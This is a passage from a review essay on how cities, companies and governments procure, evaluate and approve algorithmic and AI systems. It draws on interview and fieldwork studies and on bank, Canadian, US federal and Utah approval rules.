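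Even well-informed buyers have difficulty comparing vendors. No standard test data exists for most public uses, so each vendor reports results on its own private data. A city could instead test the software on its own past cases, as Amsterdam did, but few of these cities could do so before buying.

### Signing before trying

The cities generally had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's system, so they had to settle what the vendor would do about errors before seeing any. They rarely renegotiated afterwards. Three interviewees regretted the terms of a contract after harms appeared. One city had trouble reaching a vendor and discovered that its contract included only five support phone calls.

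Another city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked well. The vendor provided no performance results and no advice on how to measure performance, so city staff created their own measures. Many interviewees thought vendors should do this monitoring, but a vendor has little reason to look for faults in a product the city is already paying for. One chief information officer preferred that his city do the testing, partly because a vendor might report only the good results.

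Long contracts prolong the problem. The contracts Kim and Kesari examined had an average term of seven years. They cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which signed a contract in 2013 for a system that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud over the next two years. Neither that contract nor the ten-year contract for the replacement system had meaningful provisions for testing bias or independently auditing performance. Kim and Kesari argue that such provisions could have revealed the errors early. That is plausible, though a right to audit helps only if somebody at the agency uses it and can act on the result.

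To learn more before committing to a system, some cities sign short contracts, run pilots or invite vendors to events where city staff can try their products. These arrangements reduce the risk of being tied to a bad system, but they are also among the informal routes by which cities acquire AI without scrutiny. It therefore matters a lot whether anyone sets an end date for the pilot and says what result would end it.

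### Separate reviews for AI

Three of the seven cities had responded by creating a review for AI, separate from the purchasing process and run by IT staff. An employee who wanted a system filled in a form or opened a support ticket. The reviewers then assessed how the system might benefit or harm people and could ask the vendor for changes. Unlike the impact assessments that some laws require, these reviews were mostly the cities' own invention, and some were informal.

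The main advantage of these reviews is that they apply to tools at any price. "It doesn't matter [to us] if it's free or not," one privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues. A review can therefore catch a free transcription service or a $20 subscription if the employee reports it.

Reviewers cannot study every system closely. Most of the cities with privacy staff had two to five people to review all technology purchases, and several made the same people responsible for AI without adding staff. Some reviewers therefore sort systems by risk first. They may approve a low-risk system within a day, while one city required further assessment, rules for use and regular monitoring for high-risk systems. In San José, California, the privacy office also approves low-risk requests quickly and carries out an impact assessment for the rest, according to Kim and Kesari.

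Sorting by risk makes more sense than sorting by price, but it depends on an accurate description of what the system will do. A department that plans to use a tool to summarize case files might fairly call it low-risk. If staff later use the summaries to decide which families to visit, the risk changes but the original approval still stands.

Some systems also never go through review. One city built its AI review into an online purchasing system that its staff had used for years, so an IT analyst there was fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. In most of the other cities, IT staff became involved only when a formal competition began. Neither approach would catch a feature that a vendor switches on after the purchase, unless the contract requires the vendor to announce it.

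In one negotiation, a vendor proposed counting visitors to city buildings with live video. City staff asked, on privacy grounds, whether the video was necessary, and the vendor trained a model to count people from other data instead. However, Johnson and colleagues report that in many cities a risk assessment had no immediate consequence. Staff were encouraged, but not required, to reduce the risks it identified.

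These reviews were less than a year old when the interviews took place, and cities have had more than two years since to change them. The spending limits and the reuse of contracts go back decades and have probably changed less.

### What vendors disclose

Cities that want better answers from vendors can use a standard set of questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments founded in 2023, publishes a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors complete it voluntarily, but the coalition requires it from those that want to join. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

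Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organization. They settled disagreements by discussion. Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, where 16 of the 39 sheets received a 3.

They did much worse on the information needed to judge quality. On training data, 22 sheets earned the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Another ten earned a 2, so only seven had a substantive answer. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, and 18 of those listed a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. Another answered with the time its product saved in writing reports, which does not show whether the reports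 were right.

#### Why the answers are thin

The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable collection, and vendors saw them partly as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. Vendors also feared that competitors would read a detailed answer, either in the collection or through a public records request. Other vendors could not answer because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it.

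The sheets may understate what a city can find out, since a vendor might disclose more in a private meeting than in public. But the sample probably also overstates it, because it includes only vendors that chose to fill in the sheet. The scores also reflect the judgement of specialists, and a procurement officer with no technical training might learn less from the same answers.

The researchers volunteered in the coalition during the study and presented interim results to its members. This gave them unusual access to vendors. It may also have made them more inclined to look for a useful role for the sheets, although the sheets scored poorly. Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of seven cities, so the two projects are not fully independent.

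#### How agencies use the sheets

Agencies wanted different things from the same document. Some hoped to use it to judge whether a system was good enough to buy, and one program manager said she always thought about training data because the technology puts women and people of color at greater risk. A finance specialist wanted to know only how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether the document is complete, so one with vague answers to every question could pass.

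Agencies got more out of a sheet when they used it to start a conversation with the vendor. If a vendor wrote that a human reviews every output, the agency could ask who that person is and how long each review takes. At NaviHealth or Cigna, the answers to those questions would have revealed far more than the original statement. One privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use an imperfect answer against it.

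Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise agencies not to rely on the sheets for technical evaluation and to add audits, pilots or tests. Kim and Kesari are more hopeful about the sheets and want states to require one for every contract and renewal, under the principle "no test, no renewal". They also call for testing, which narrows the disagreement. A compulsory sheet would give vendors a reason to fill it in, but they could keep writing "high accuracy" unless the buyer was willing to reject that answer.

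### What gives a buyer more power

Some buyers can reject an answer more easily than others. A senior IT manager told Johnson and colleagues that vendors can afford to lose a city's contract because they can easily find another city to buy the same product. One city adopted a rule requiring officials to make a reasonable effort to avoid AI that violated intellectual property laws. A generative AI vendor said the rule disqualified its product, and the city's chief technology officer wondered whether the standard was too high or the technology too risky.

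Other interviewers have heard similar complaints. Kawakami and colleagues (2024) asked leaders of public agencies how they decide whether to adopt a proposed AI system. According to Johnson and colleagues' summary of the results, agencies had little leverage in contract negotiations, dealt with secretive vendors and did not always know when new AI features were in use. Vendors controlled much of the information and many of the terms, which weakened the leaders' formal authority to adopt a system. Interviews with procurement professionals in Uganda and Kenya, and with American federal employees, also found that buyers knew too little about the risks and worried about vendors' secrecy. The small samples in these studies are less of a concern because separate groups of researchers heard the same complaints in different places.

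Frontline departments also put pressure on reviewers. The senior IT manager described colleagues who want to "buy the cool thing" and get promoted, and an IT director said some get angry when a review delays them. Reviewers under this pressure have to bargain with their colleagues as well as the vendor.

The European interviews produced a list of practices that might strengthen the buyer. According to OwnYourAI, Hudig, Kallina and Singh recommend that public bodies:

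- buy jointly, and share their experience of vendors, including failures
- describe the problem they want to solve and let vendors propose solutions, instead of specifying a product
- train procurement staff and involve technical and legal experts from the start
- secure rights over their data and plan how they would switch to another supplier
- write quality checks into the call for proposals, and monitoring into the contract.

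Joint buying gives small authorities the bargaining power of a large customer, but similar cooperative contracts in America have spread weak terms along with low prices. The benefit therefore depends on what the lead buyer asks for. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) gives the useful example of requiring that staff can override every recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer could later use those records to check how often staff depart from the software's recommendations.

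Nobody has yet shown that these practices lead to better purchases, though interviewees and researchers consider them promising. Most of the 16 people in the European study were consultants, researchers or other advisers, and only a few worked in the ministries and cities that buy these systems. A stronger test would compare what similar authorities obtained from the same vendor with and without a joint purchase.

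Residents could also put pressure on vendors, but most of the American cities did not involve them in buying AI. Officials feared criticism of past purchases, and some pointed to rules that keep proposals secret so that vendors compete fairly. One city asked neighbourhood associations about uses such as police licence plate readers. The researchers also did not interview residents, so the study does not show what someone wrongly flagged by such a system would have told the city to ask before signing a contract.

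## Fieldwork inside organizations that adopt algorithms

Fieldworkers spend months or years inside an organization, sitting in on meetings and watching people work. They can see a manager change her mind about a tool, or notice that nobody has used it for weeks, while interviews with buyers depend on what people remember and choose to tell. The method is slow, so each study covers only one or a few organizations.

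### How a hospital judged five diagnostic tools

For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf followed the radiology department of a large American hospital from January to November 2019 while it considered five machine-learning tools. One outlined brain tumours on scans, and another estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. Two looked for breast cancer, one on mammograms and the other on ultrasound images. The last moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. Most of the 23 managers they studied also worked as radiologists, so they knew the job the tools were supposed to do.

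The managers began with the accuracy figures that developers had published, especially the AUC, or "area under the curve". If a tool scores scans by how likely they are to show cancer, its AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The bone age tool had a reported AUC of 0.989. The mammogram tool's was 0.93, 0.11 higher than the radiologists'.

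To calculate an AUC, somebody must first decide which scans show cancer. Developers call these answers the "ground truth", even when they are only an expert's opinion. In the invented example below, an expert labels six patients from one scan each, and biopsies later show who has cancer.

| Patient | Tool's score | Expert's label | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Cancer | Cancer |
| B | 0.8 | Cancer | No cancer |
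| C | 0.7 | Cancer | Cancer |
| D | 0.4 | No cancer | Cancer |
| E | 0.3 | No cancer | No cancer |
| F | 0.1 | No cancer | No cancer |

According to the expert, A, B and C have cancer and D, E and F do not. There are nine ways to pair a patient who has cancer with one who does not, and the tool gives the patient with cancer the higher score in all nine, so its AUC is 1. According to the biopsies, A, C and D have cancer. The tool ranks only seven of the nine resulting pairs correctly, because it scored B above C and D, so its AUC falls to 0.78. The expert might have avoided both mistakes by looking at earlier scans, which could have shown that B's lump had not changed for years and that D's was new.

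At first the managers asked mainly who had produced the labels. One said she would trust labels from paediatric radiologists more than labels from college students. The department then tested the tools on its own cases, mostly using its own radiologists' opinions as the correct answers. All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager said that when the brain tumour tool outlines a tumour, it "takes half the scalp with it."

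To find an explanation, the managers began to ask how the experts had reached their answers. They learned that the radiologists in the mammogram study had worked without patients' earlier images, so that they and the software would have the same information. In daily practice, radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore those images. Lebovitz and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the labels, but they also say this tool's labels came from biopsy results. If so, the missing images would have lowered the radiologists' score instead, and the tool's lead of 0.11 would overstate its advantage.

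The hospital's own tests had a similar weakness, because they compared the brain tumour tool, and in most cases both breast tools, with a single radiologist's opinion. Research that Lebovitz and colleagues cite puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. If a radiologist is wrong about 15% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect tool will disagree with her 15% of the time. A tool that is only as accurate as she is, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, will disagree with her about 25% of the time. Errors in the radiologists' labels may therefore partly explain the disappointing results. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." Most American hospitals with predictive models say they test them for accuracy, but some of those tests may also rely on such labels.

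The same problem arises in hiring as in medicine. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of a hiring tool that learns from past candidates labeled good or not good. If a prejudiced manager labeled them, a tool with a high AUC would be good at reproducing that prejudice.

#### Approving tools without knowing their accuracy

The department moved towards using three of the five tools, although it had not established how accurate any of them was. Managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost any tool would be better. They also hoped the bone age tool would help them explore a task with no agreed standard. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less certain. When the mammogram tool and a radiologist disagreed, managers could not always tell which was wrong. The ultrasound tool could slow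 doctors down because they had to draw a box around each lesion.

The chest X-ray tool faced the least scrutiny. The department's chair had already given it a "stamp of approval", and one manager expected no further questions as long as it was efficient. Managers also tolerated more errors from this tool because it only reordered the queue, and radiologists would still read every X-ray. Asking for less proof is reasonable when software controls less of the decision, but a patient whom the tool wrongly ranked as non-urgent could wait longer for treatment, so the managers still needed to know how often that happened.

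### Salespeople who pretended to use a model

The radiologists examined their tools openly and kept the final say over diagnoses. Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021), in *Make way for the algorithms*, studied a telecommunications company whose sales staff instead pretended to go along with a new predictive model. They relied on personal contact with customers and did not want the change, so they carried on much as before. Their pretence allowed the model's supporters to promote it more strongly, which encouraged more pretence. Eventually the department relied on the model's predictions instead of close knowledge of customers.

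Lebovitz and colleagues, who discuss the case, add that the half-hearted use produced new data, which trained the model further and made it look more legitimate. The company eventually laid off the entire sales staff.

For example, suppose a saleswoman plans to phone ten customers she knows are ready to buy. She finds six of them on the model's list and records those six calls as following its advice. Five of the six buy something, so the company's records show a success rate of 83% for the model, although she would have made the same calls without it. If she had openly ignored the list, as the restaurant inspectors often did with theirs, the company could have compared her choices with the model's.

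*Make Way for the Algorithms* uses the term "regime of knowing" for a shared understanding of what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who has the authority to decide this. The sales staff tried to protect their regime by hiding their disagreement, but this also hid the evidence that their own knowledge was producing sales. The company might have cut the jobs anyway to save money, which a study of one company cannot rule out. Still, the case gives approvers a reason not to treat frequent use of a system as proof that it works.

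### Police staff who replaced the predictions

Dutch police staff also stopped relying on an algorithm without telling their managers, but they gained authority by doing so. Waardenburg (2021) describes this in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, based on fieldwork from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed intelligence officers at a station in a large city for 565 hours and interviewed 33 people, including police managers and data scientists. She later published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

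The police's own data scientists had built the Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft are most likely. It divides the country into small squares and uses three years of crime records, along with population data such as house prices and residents' ages. Squares with a high predicted risk appear in colour on a map. After a test in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy recommended that intelligence officers explain the predictions to the managers who allocate patrols. These officers had low-status office jobs looking up information for colleagues and no training in machine learning.

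The officers began by copying the predictions into a document every week, which meant selecting time slots from a menu 168 times. Managers found the long lists useless, so the officers asked police colleagues what they needed to know and began to edit. They cut the average number of time slots from 28 to five and the number of locations from 56 to two. They also deleted predictions they considered implausible and added possible explanations, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former prisoners.

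They also added suspects to the predictions. The police had kept data about individuals out of the system to prevent profiling, but the managers told the officers that predictions would make more sense with suspects attached. The officers then listed people who had been criminally active in the area. A prediction about a place could become a reason to watch a particular person, without any change to the software. The police may use records of suspects for other purposes, but attaching them to the predictions undid a limit that the designers had set deliberately, which was drift if that limit was part of the system's mandate.

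The managers were pleased with the edited predictions. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm and invited the intelligence officers to present their advice for about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings. Waardenburg points out that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. The managers increased the officers' influence without comparing the station with similar ones that did not use the system.

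#### How the algorithm dropped out

The officers wanted to know why the system turned a particular square red. One said that even the top three reasons would help. The data scientists gave them a list of the variables but didn't tell them which mattered most for each prediction. When an officer reported that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

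Eventually the officers gave up trying to understand the system and asked the local IT desk for their own tool. It ran in Excel, organized past police reports and made no predictions. They based their advice on it and sometimes checked afterwards whether the algorithm's predictions matched. At management meetings they showed a single slide with a recommendation and no source. The managers, who often looked at their phones during the presentation, usually followed the advice and never noticed the switch. The data scientists also believed that the station was still using their predictions.

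The managers kept formal authority over patrols, but the intelligence officers had gained much of the effective authority. No manager had approved the Excel tool as a replacement.

Waardenburg attributes the replacement to the opacity of machine learning, which the officers could not overcome however hard they tried. That may be too strong for this system, which used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable a weight. A data scientist could have multiplied the weights by the values for each square and listed the variables that contributed most. The list would have been imperfect, because many of the variables overlap, but it would have come close to the top three that the officer wanted. The separation between the data scientists and the intelligence officers may have mattered as much as the mathematics. They worked in different buildings and met about twice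 a year.

### When experts must explain decisions they cannot change

The intelligence officers could replace a prediction before a manager saw it. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three workplaces where experts had much less freedom. In each, senior management introduced an AI tool to make decisions that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool, but they still had to present its decisions to clients.

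| Workplace | Fieldwork | Decision made by AI | Who explains it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bank | January 2019 to January 2025 | Whether to approve a loan | Loan consultants to customers |
| Biotechnology company | March 2021 to April 2023 | Which seeds to select | Seed sorters to supply chain managers |
| Consumer goods company | October 2018 to April 2022 | Which job candidates to select | Recruiters to senior managers |

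The researchers watched the experts at work and held 139 interviews and informal conversations across the three sites. Clients were more willing to accept a decision when the expert had learned what the clients wanted to know and adapted the explanation to it. This helped the experts regain some of their standing. Where experts did not adapt their explanations, clients could neither understand nor support the decisions they received.

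Experts who regained a client's trust still did not regain control of the decision. A good explanation could also make a bad decision easier to accept. The bank gave its consultants a page of rules that approximated why the AI had rejected a loan, so a consultant could give a customer a clear and convincing reason that had little to do with the actual rejection.

### An algorithm that crossed team boundaries

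All these organizations gave software a task that was already somebody's job. *The Algorithm and the Org Chart* reports on ten months of fieldwork at an American online retailer it calls AlgoCo, where an algorithm performed best when it did not follow the company's division of work. Valentine and Hinds (2021) date the start of the observations to 2017 in an earlier paper on the same company, *"Rolling Up the Leaf Node" To New Levels of Analysis*.

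The department that chose which clothes to stock employed more than 200 people. Each buyer was responsible for one type of product, such as men's denim, and had performance targets for it. Data scientists built an algorithm that used past sales to recommend the best selection of styles for each buyer. The turning point came when the buyers and data scientists saw that the algorithm recommended different clothes for a whole team than for each buyer separately, and that the team-wide plan scored better.

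The reason is easier to see with made-up numbers. A women's denim buyer and a men's denim buyer each have room for two styles.

| Expected profit | Best style | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's denim | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |
| Men's denim | $7,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |

If each buyer picks the best two, the company can expect a profit of $30,000. If the algorithm picks the best four from both lists, it will choose three women's styles and one men's style. This raises the expected total to $34,000 but cuts the profit from men's denim from $11,000 to $7,000. The men's buyer would have good reason to object, and the women's buyer has no right to take his space, so only somebody with authority over both could accept the plan.

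The algorithm also found styles, such as masculine clothes for women, that buyers had missed because of how their work was divided. According to *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, the company began to rethink its division of roles as a result. Valentine and Hinds go further and report that buyers and planners had to reorganize their roles and hierarchies to use the tools.

This could give the data scientists a great deal of influence, because somebody has to choose which decisions the algorithm considers together and what it maximizes. They were already powerful at AlgoCo. Their department employed about 100 people, its head reported directly to the chief executive, and they kept control of their algorithms after other departments began using them. But a plan that scores better on the chosen measures is not necessarily better for the company. If the measures cover only short-term sales, for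 example, the algorithm might neglect a small product line the company wants to build up.

Most companies may avoid redesigning whole processes around algorithms. For *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work*, Amaya and Holweg (2024) conducted 55 interviews over two years in four business areas of a multinational energy company. Redesigning a whole process generally brought larger improvements than automating a single task, but the business areas often preferred to automate a task because it was simpler and fitted their existing habits. An approver who considers one department's request at a time is likely to see mostly proposals to automate single tasks.

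### Leaving the choice to the users

For *Disengagement through Algorithms*, Poiroux (2024) interviewed 40 managers, engineers and expert users in six European projects. He suggests that the people who started these projects used algorithms to stop telling experts what to decide, leaving the experts to choose and to take responsibility for the choice. In his account, they were not trying to automate work or replace anyone.

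Adopting an algorithm does not always take authority away from the people who use it. A head office that used to issue detailed instructions might instead give its engineers a tool that compares the options and leave the decision to them. The software would then replace some of the head office's control, and the engineers would have more discretion.

The evidence is thinner than in the studies based on long observation, with forty interviews across six projects, an average of fewer than seven per project. The people who start a project also have reason to describe it as helpful to users, though Poiroux spoke to users too, which makes a one-sidedly favorable account less likely. Leaving the choice to users can also suit a manager who wants to avoid blame.

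Poiroux found that these projects judged their algorithms largely by whether users found them useful, understandable and satisfying. Experts who make the final decision will not use a tool they dislike, so their opinion of it matters. But user satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing the algorithm, as the Dutch police managers were very satisfied with advice that no longer came from theirs.

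### When algorithms delegate to people

*When Algorithms Delegate to Humans* (2025) draws on Uber's patents and interviews with drivers and passengers to examine how the ride-hailing company's software assigns work to people. Many algorithms together pass tasks, and responsibility for completing them, to many people. A driver may be responsible for a trip without having had any say in how the software assigned it.

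Even so, the algorithms cannot delegate without information from people, such as where a passenger wants to go and whether a driver is available. The study therefore questions theories that describe algorithms as unusually independent of humans. It calls the arrangement "distributed delegation" because no single algorithm or person does the delegating.

But supplying information does not confer authority. A driver can decline a trip but cannot change the rule for offering trips. Uber had delegated the assignment of work to algorithms before they delegated anything to anyone else. The study's sources limit what it can show about Uber's internal choices. A patent may describe a system that differs from the one a company runs, and drivers and passengers see only their own side of the app.

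### Why authority moved in different directions

The table compares who could change the software's output with who gained influence. The last column is an interpretation of the studies, which do not all use the term "effective authority".

| Site | Who could change or ignore the output | Where effective authority went |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Radiologists | Stayed with the radiologists |
| Telecommunications company | Sales staff, who hid their disagreement | To the model and those promoting it |
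| Dutch police | Intelligence officers, before managers saw the output | To the intelligence officers |
| Bank, biotechnology and consumer goods companies | Few people below senior management | To the AI tools |
| Online retailer | Buyers, for their own products | Partly to the algorithm and its designers |
| Six European projects | Expert users | To the users |
| Uber | Drivers, who could decline individual trips | To the algorithms, which still needed people's input |

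The telecommunications sales staff and the Dutch intelligence officers were both free to ignore their algorithms, and both concealed that they used them, but only the intelligence officers gained authority. This freedom therefore does not explain the pattern by itself. Concealment helped the intelligence officers because they controlled what their managers saw, and the managers associated the advice with them. It harmed the sales staff, whose work the software was learning from, because other people could read their records as evidence for the model.

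Formal decisions by senior managers mattered more at the three companies where AI took over decisions from experts. Those experts could not quietly substitute their own judgement, however well they understood their clients. Measured performance seems to have mattered most at the online retailer, where the algorithm could quantify the cost of keeping teams separate. In the police, nobody appears to have compared the algorithm's accuracy with the intelligence officers' before relying on the officers' advice.

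### How far a single case can go

A close study of one organization can show step by step how a change happened, and it can disprove a general claim. The Dutch police station shows that an organization can report using an algorithm long after its staff have stopped relying on it, but it can't show how common this is. If only one station in 20 had replaced the predictions, a researcher who picked a station at random would still have a 5% chance of finding what Waardenburg found.

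Researchers seldom choose organizations at random, because they need one that will let them in and has something worth explaining. The researchers who studied AlgoCo chose it for its record of using algorithms successfully, which probably made it readier than most companies to reorganize around one. Mayer and colleagues began their three cases as separate studies and only later noticed what the cases had in common. Huysman co-wrote both the sales study and the published police study, so the two may share some assumptions about what to look for.

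A researcher who stays in an organization for years can also affect what happens there. Waardenburg searched databases for the intelligence officers and taught new colleagues to use the system. She came to know the work in a detail that an interviewer could hardly match, but she also became part of the office she was describing.

She did find some evidence from beyond the one station. By the end of her fieldwork, intelligence officers at the regional and national meetings she attended agreed that they needed to replace the algorithm's predictions. This suggests that the problem was widespread, although some of those officers may not have actually replaced the predictions. A researcher could have measured how common the practice was by comparing one week's map from each station with the advice that managers there received.

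## Approval rules, internal controls and public registers

The Dutch police managers never approved the Excel tool that replaced their algorithm and did not notice the change. To prevent this, many organizations have rules that specify what staff must check before a system goes into use, who must approve it, and which later changes need new approval. Some of the most detailed rules come from American bank regulators.

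### How bank regulators wanted models checked

Banks use statistical models to score loan applicants, estimate losses and detect fraud. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve's version. The text from the Comptroller's office, OCC (2011), sets out roughly these steps for a new model:

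1. The business unit that owns the model reports it, and the bank enters it in an inventory. The entry records the model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions, and who is responsible for it.
2. People who did not build the model, will not use it and have no stake in the result validate it. They examine its design and data and test how it behaves with unusual inputs.
3. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank forbids the model or allows it only under tight limits until someone fixes them. If the faults are too severe to fix, the bank rejects the model.
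4. Once the model is in use, staff compare its predictions with what actually happened. The bank reviews every model at least once a year.
5. Any material change goes through validation before it takes effect.

The staff who control risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may let a business unit postpone the usual validation, but only with a deadline for finishing it and limits on the model's use in the meantime.

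If the imaginary claims office had followed these rules, it could not simply have moved its model from knee patients to stroke patients. The guidance treats an existing model in a new application much like a new model, even if the code is unchanged. The inventory would also help, because it records a model's actual use beside its intended purpose. An auditor could see whether the two differ, provided somebody updates the entry when the use changes.

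The OCC did not want to rely on users to find faults, explaining that managers rarely challenge a result that benefits them. If the software in the claims office ended payments too early, the office would save money and its head would have little reason to complain, whereas an independent validator would not benefit from the savings.

But even a good validator might overlook harm to people outside the bank, because regulators wrote the guidance mainly to protect banks from their own bad decisions. If a model turns away creditworthy applicants, the bank may lose only a little interest even when the applicants lose their homes, so it could reasonably rank that model as a lower risk than one that misprices bonds.

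### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, identified as SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| Question | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates a model? | People who neither built nor use it and have no stake in the result | Objective experts with "sufficient independence"; rigor matters more than the bank's structure |
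| Can use begin before validation? | Yes, if a lack of data or another limitation prevents it, with extra controls | Yes, for example for "an urgent business need", with extra controls |
| What if validation finds serious faults? | Forbid, restrict or reject the model | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it |
| How often should the bank review it? | At least once a year | As often as its purpose, method and changes warrant |
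| What if staff want to use it for something new? | Verify that the wider use is valid | Consider further analysis and review the existing controls |

The largest change in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is that regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

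The looser approach has a reasonable justification. If a bank has 500 models and a thorough annual review of each takes one person two weeks, it would need more than 20 full-time validators, many of whom would spend their time on models that hardly matter. The 2026 guidance lets the bank concentrate on the models whose failure would do the most damage. But the bank decides which models those are, and the guidance lets it do little more for the rest than list them and watch for changes.

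The new guidance also excludes much of the software that now makes decisions, including generative and agentic AI and rule-based processes not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A lender might use a fixed rule to reject applicants below a minimum income, a statistical model to score the rest and an AI agent to read their payslips. The guidance would cover only the statistical model. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

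In November 2026, the OCC published a framework for its bank examiners (OCC 2026). Following a recent executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI, which does not imply that the systems are unusually capable. Examiners may classify a system by what could go wrong, how much a person oversees it and how much "agency" the bank has transferred to it. A crude program that can send payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff with drafts. These criteria are a better basis for control than technical sophistication, and much better than the price limits that American cities use.

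According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down what an agent is and is not for, who may start it, what data and actions it may use, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may do this again after any material change. Such a document would be a mandate in almost every detail. The framework creates no requirements for banks, so a bank without this document would break no rule, but it might still want one in case an examiner asks.

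### Canada's impact score

Bank regulators let each bank decide how much approval a model needs, whereas Canada's federal government ties the level of approval to a score. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bureaucratic Silences* that the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. The assessment is a questionnaire on topics such as the people affected, the data and how reversible a decision is. A system's percentage of the possible risk points determines its impact level.

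| Impact level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (up to 25%) | Brief and reversible | The system | None |
| II (26–50%) | Short-term and probably reversible | The system | None |
| III (51–75%) | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV (76–100%) | Permanent and irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

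Higher levels also bring stricter duties to consult experts, train staff and explain decisions. Departments must publish their assessments and update them when a system's functions or scope change. This should catch gradual changes, but only if someone reports them.

A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk may cut its impact score by 15%. For example, this lowers a raw score of 58% to about 49% and moves the system from level III to level II. The deputy head then no longer has to approve the system, and it may decide cases without a person. Although it makes sense to reward good safeguards, this reward lets departments remove one of the most important ones, and the consequences for someone the system wrongly refuses stay the same.

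### The American label and its exceptions

The United States uses a single label, "high-impact", where Canada uses four levels. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI with this label. The label covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety, according to the definition quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm and training for the people involved.

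Agencies decide which of their own systems are high-impact, so much depends on how they read "principal basis". In August 2026 the federal personnel agency advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. That may be right for a tool that summarizes each application for a manager who reads them all. But if a tool ranks 500 applicants and the manager reads only the top 20, the ranking is the only basis for rejecting the other 480, although the agency could still describe it as support. British regulators found employers making this mistake with candidates marked red.

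Even when the label applies, an agency's chief AI officer may waive safeguards, but the agency must publish each waiver and report it to the budget office, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary of the memo. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, went further in its own policy in October 2026. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the policy, including those on prohibited uses, and that experts were alarmed.

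A power to waive rules can be useful in an emergency, when waiting for a full assessment could do more harm than skipping it. But the US chief AI officers who hold this power are also responsible for speeding up their agencies' use of AI, so refusing a waiver may conflict with that goal. Canada sends its riskiest systems for approval to a body outside the department that wants them. In both countries, though, the department assesses its own system first, and if it rates the risk low enough, nobody else has to approve the system.

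### Utah's prescribing pilot

Canada and the United States mostly ask for evidence before a system is put into use, while Utah is letting one system gain autonomy based on how it performs in use. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, describes the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). An AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

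For the first 100 patients, the AI recommends prescriptions and a physician approves each one. After that, the AI decides alone, with a physician reviewing its decisions afterwards until the 500th patient and then checking a weekly sample. This mandate is unusually clear about what the system may do and when its role may grow.

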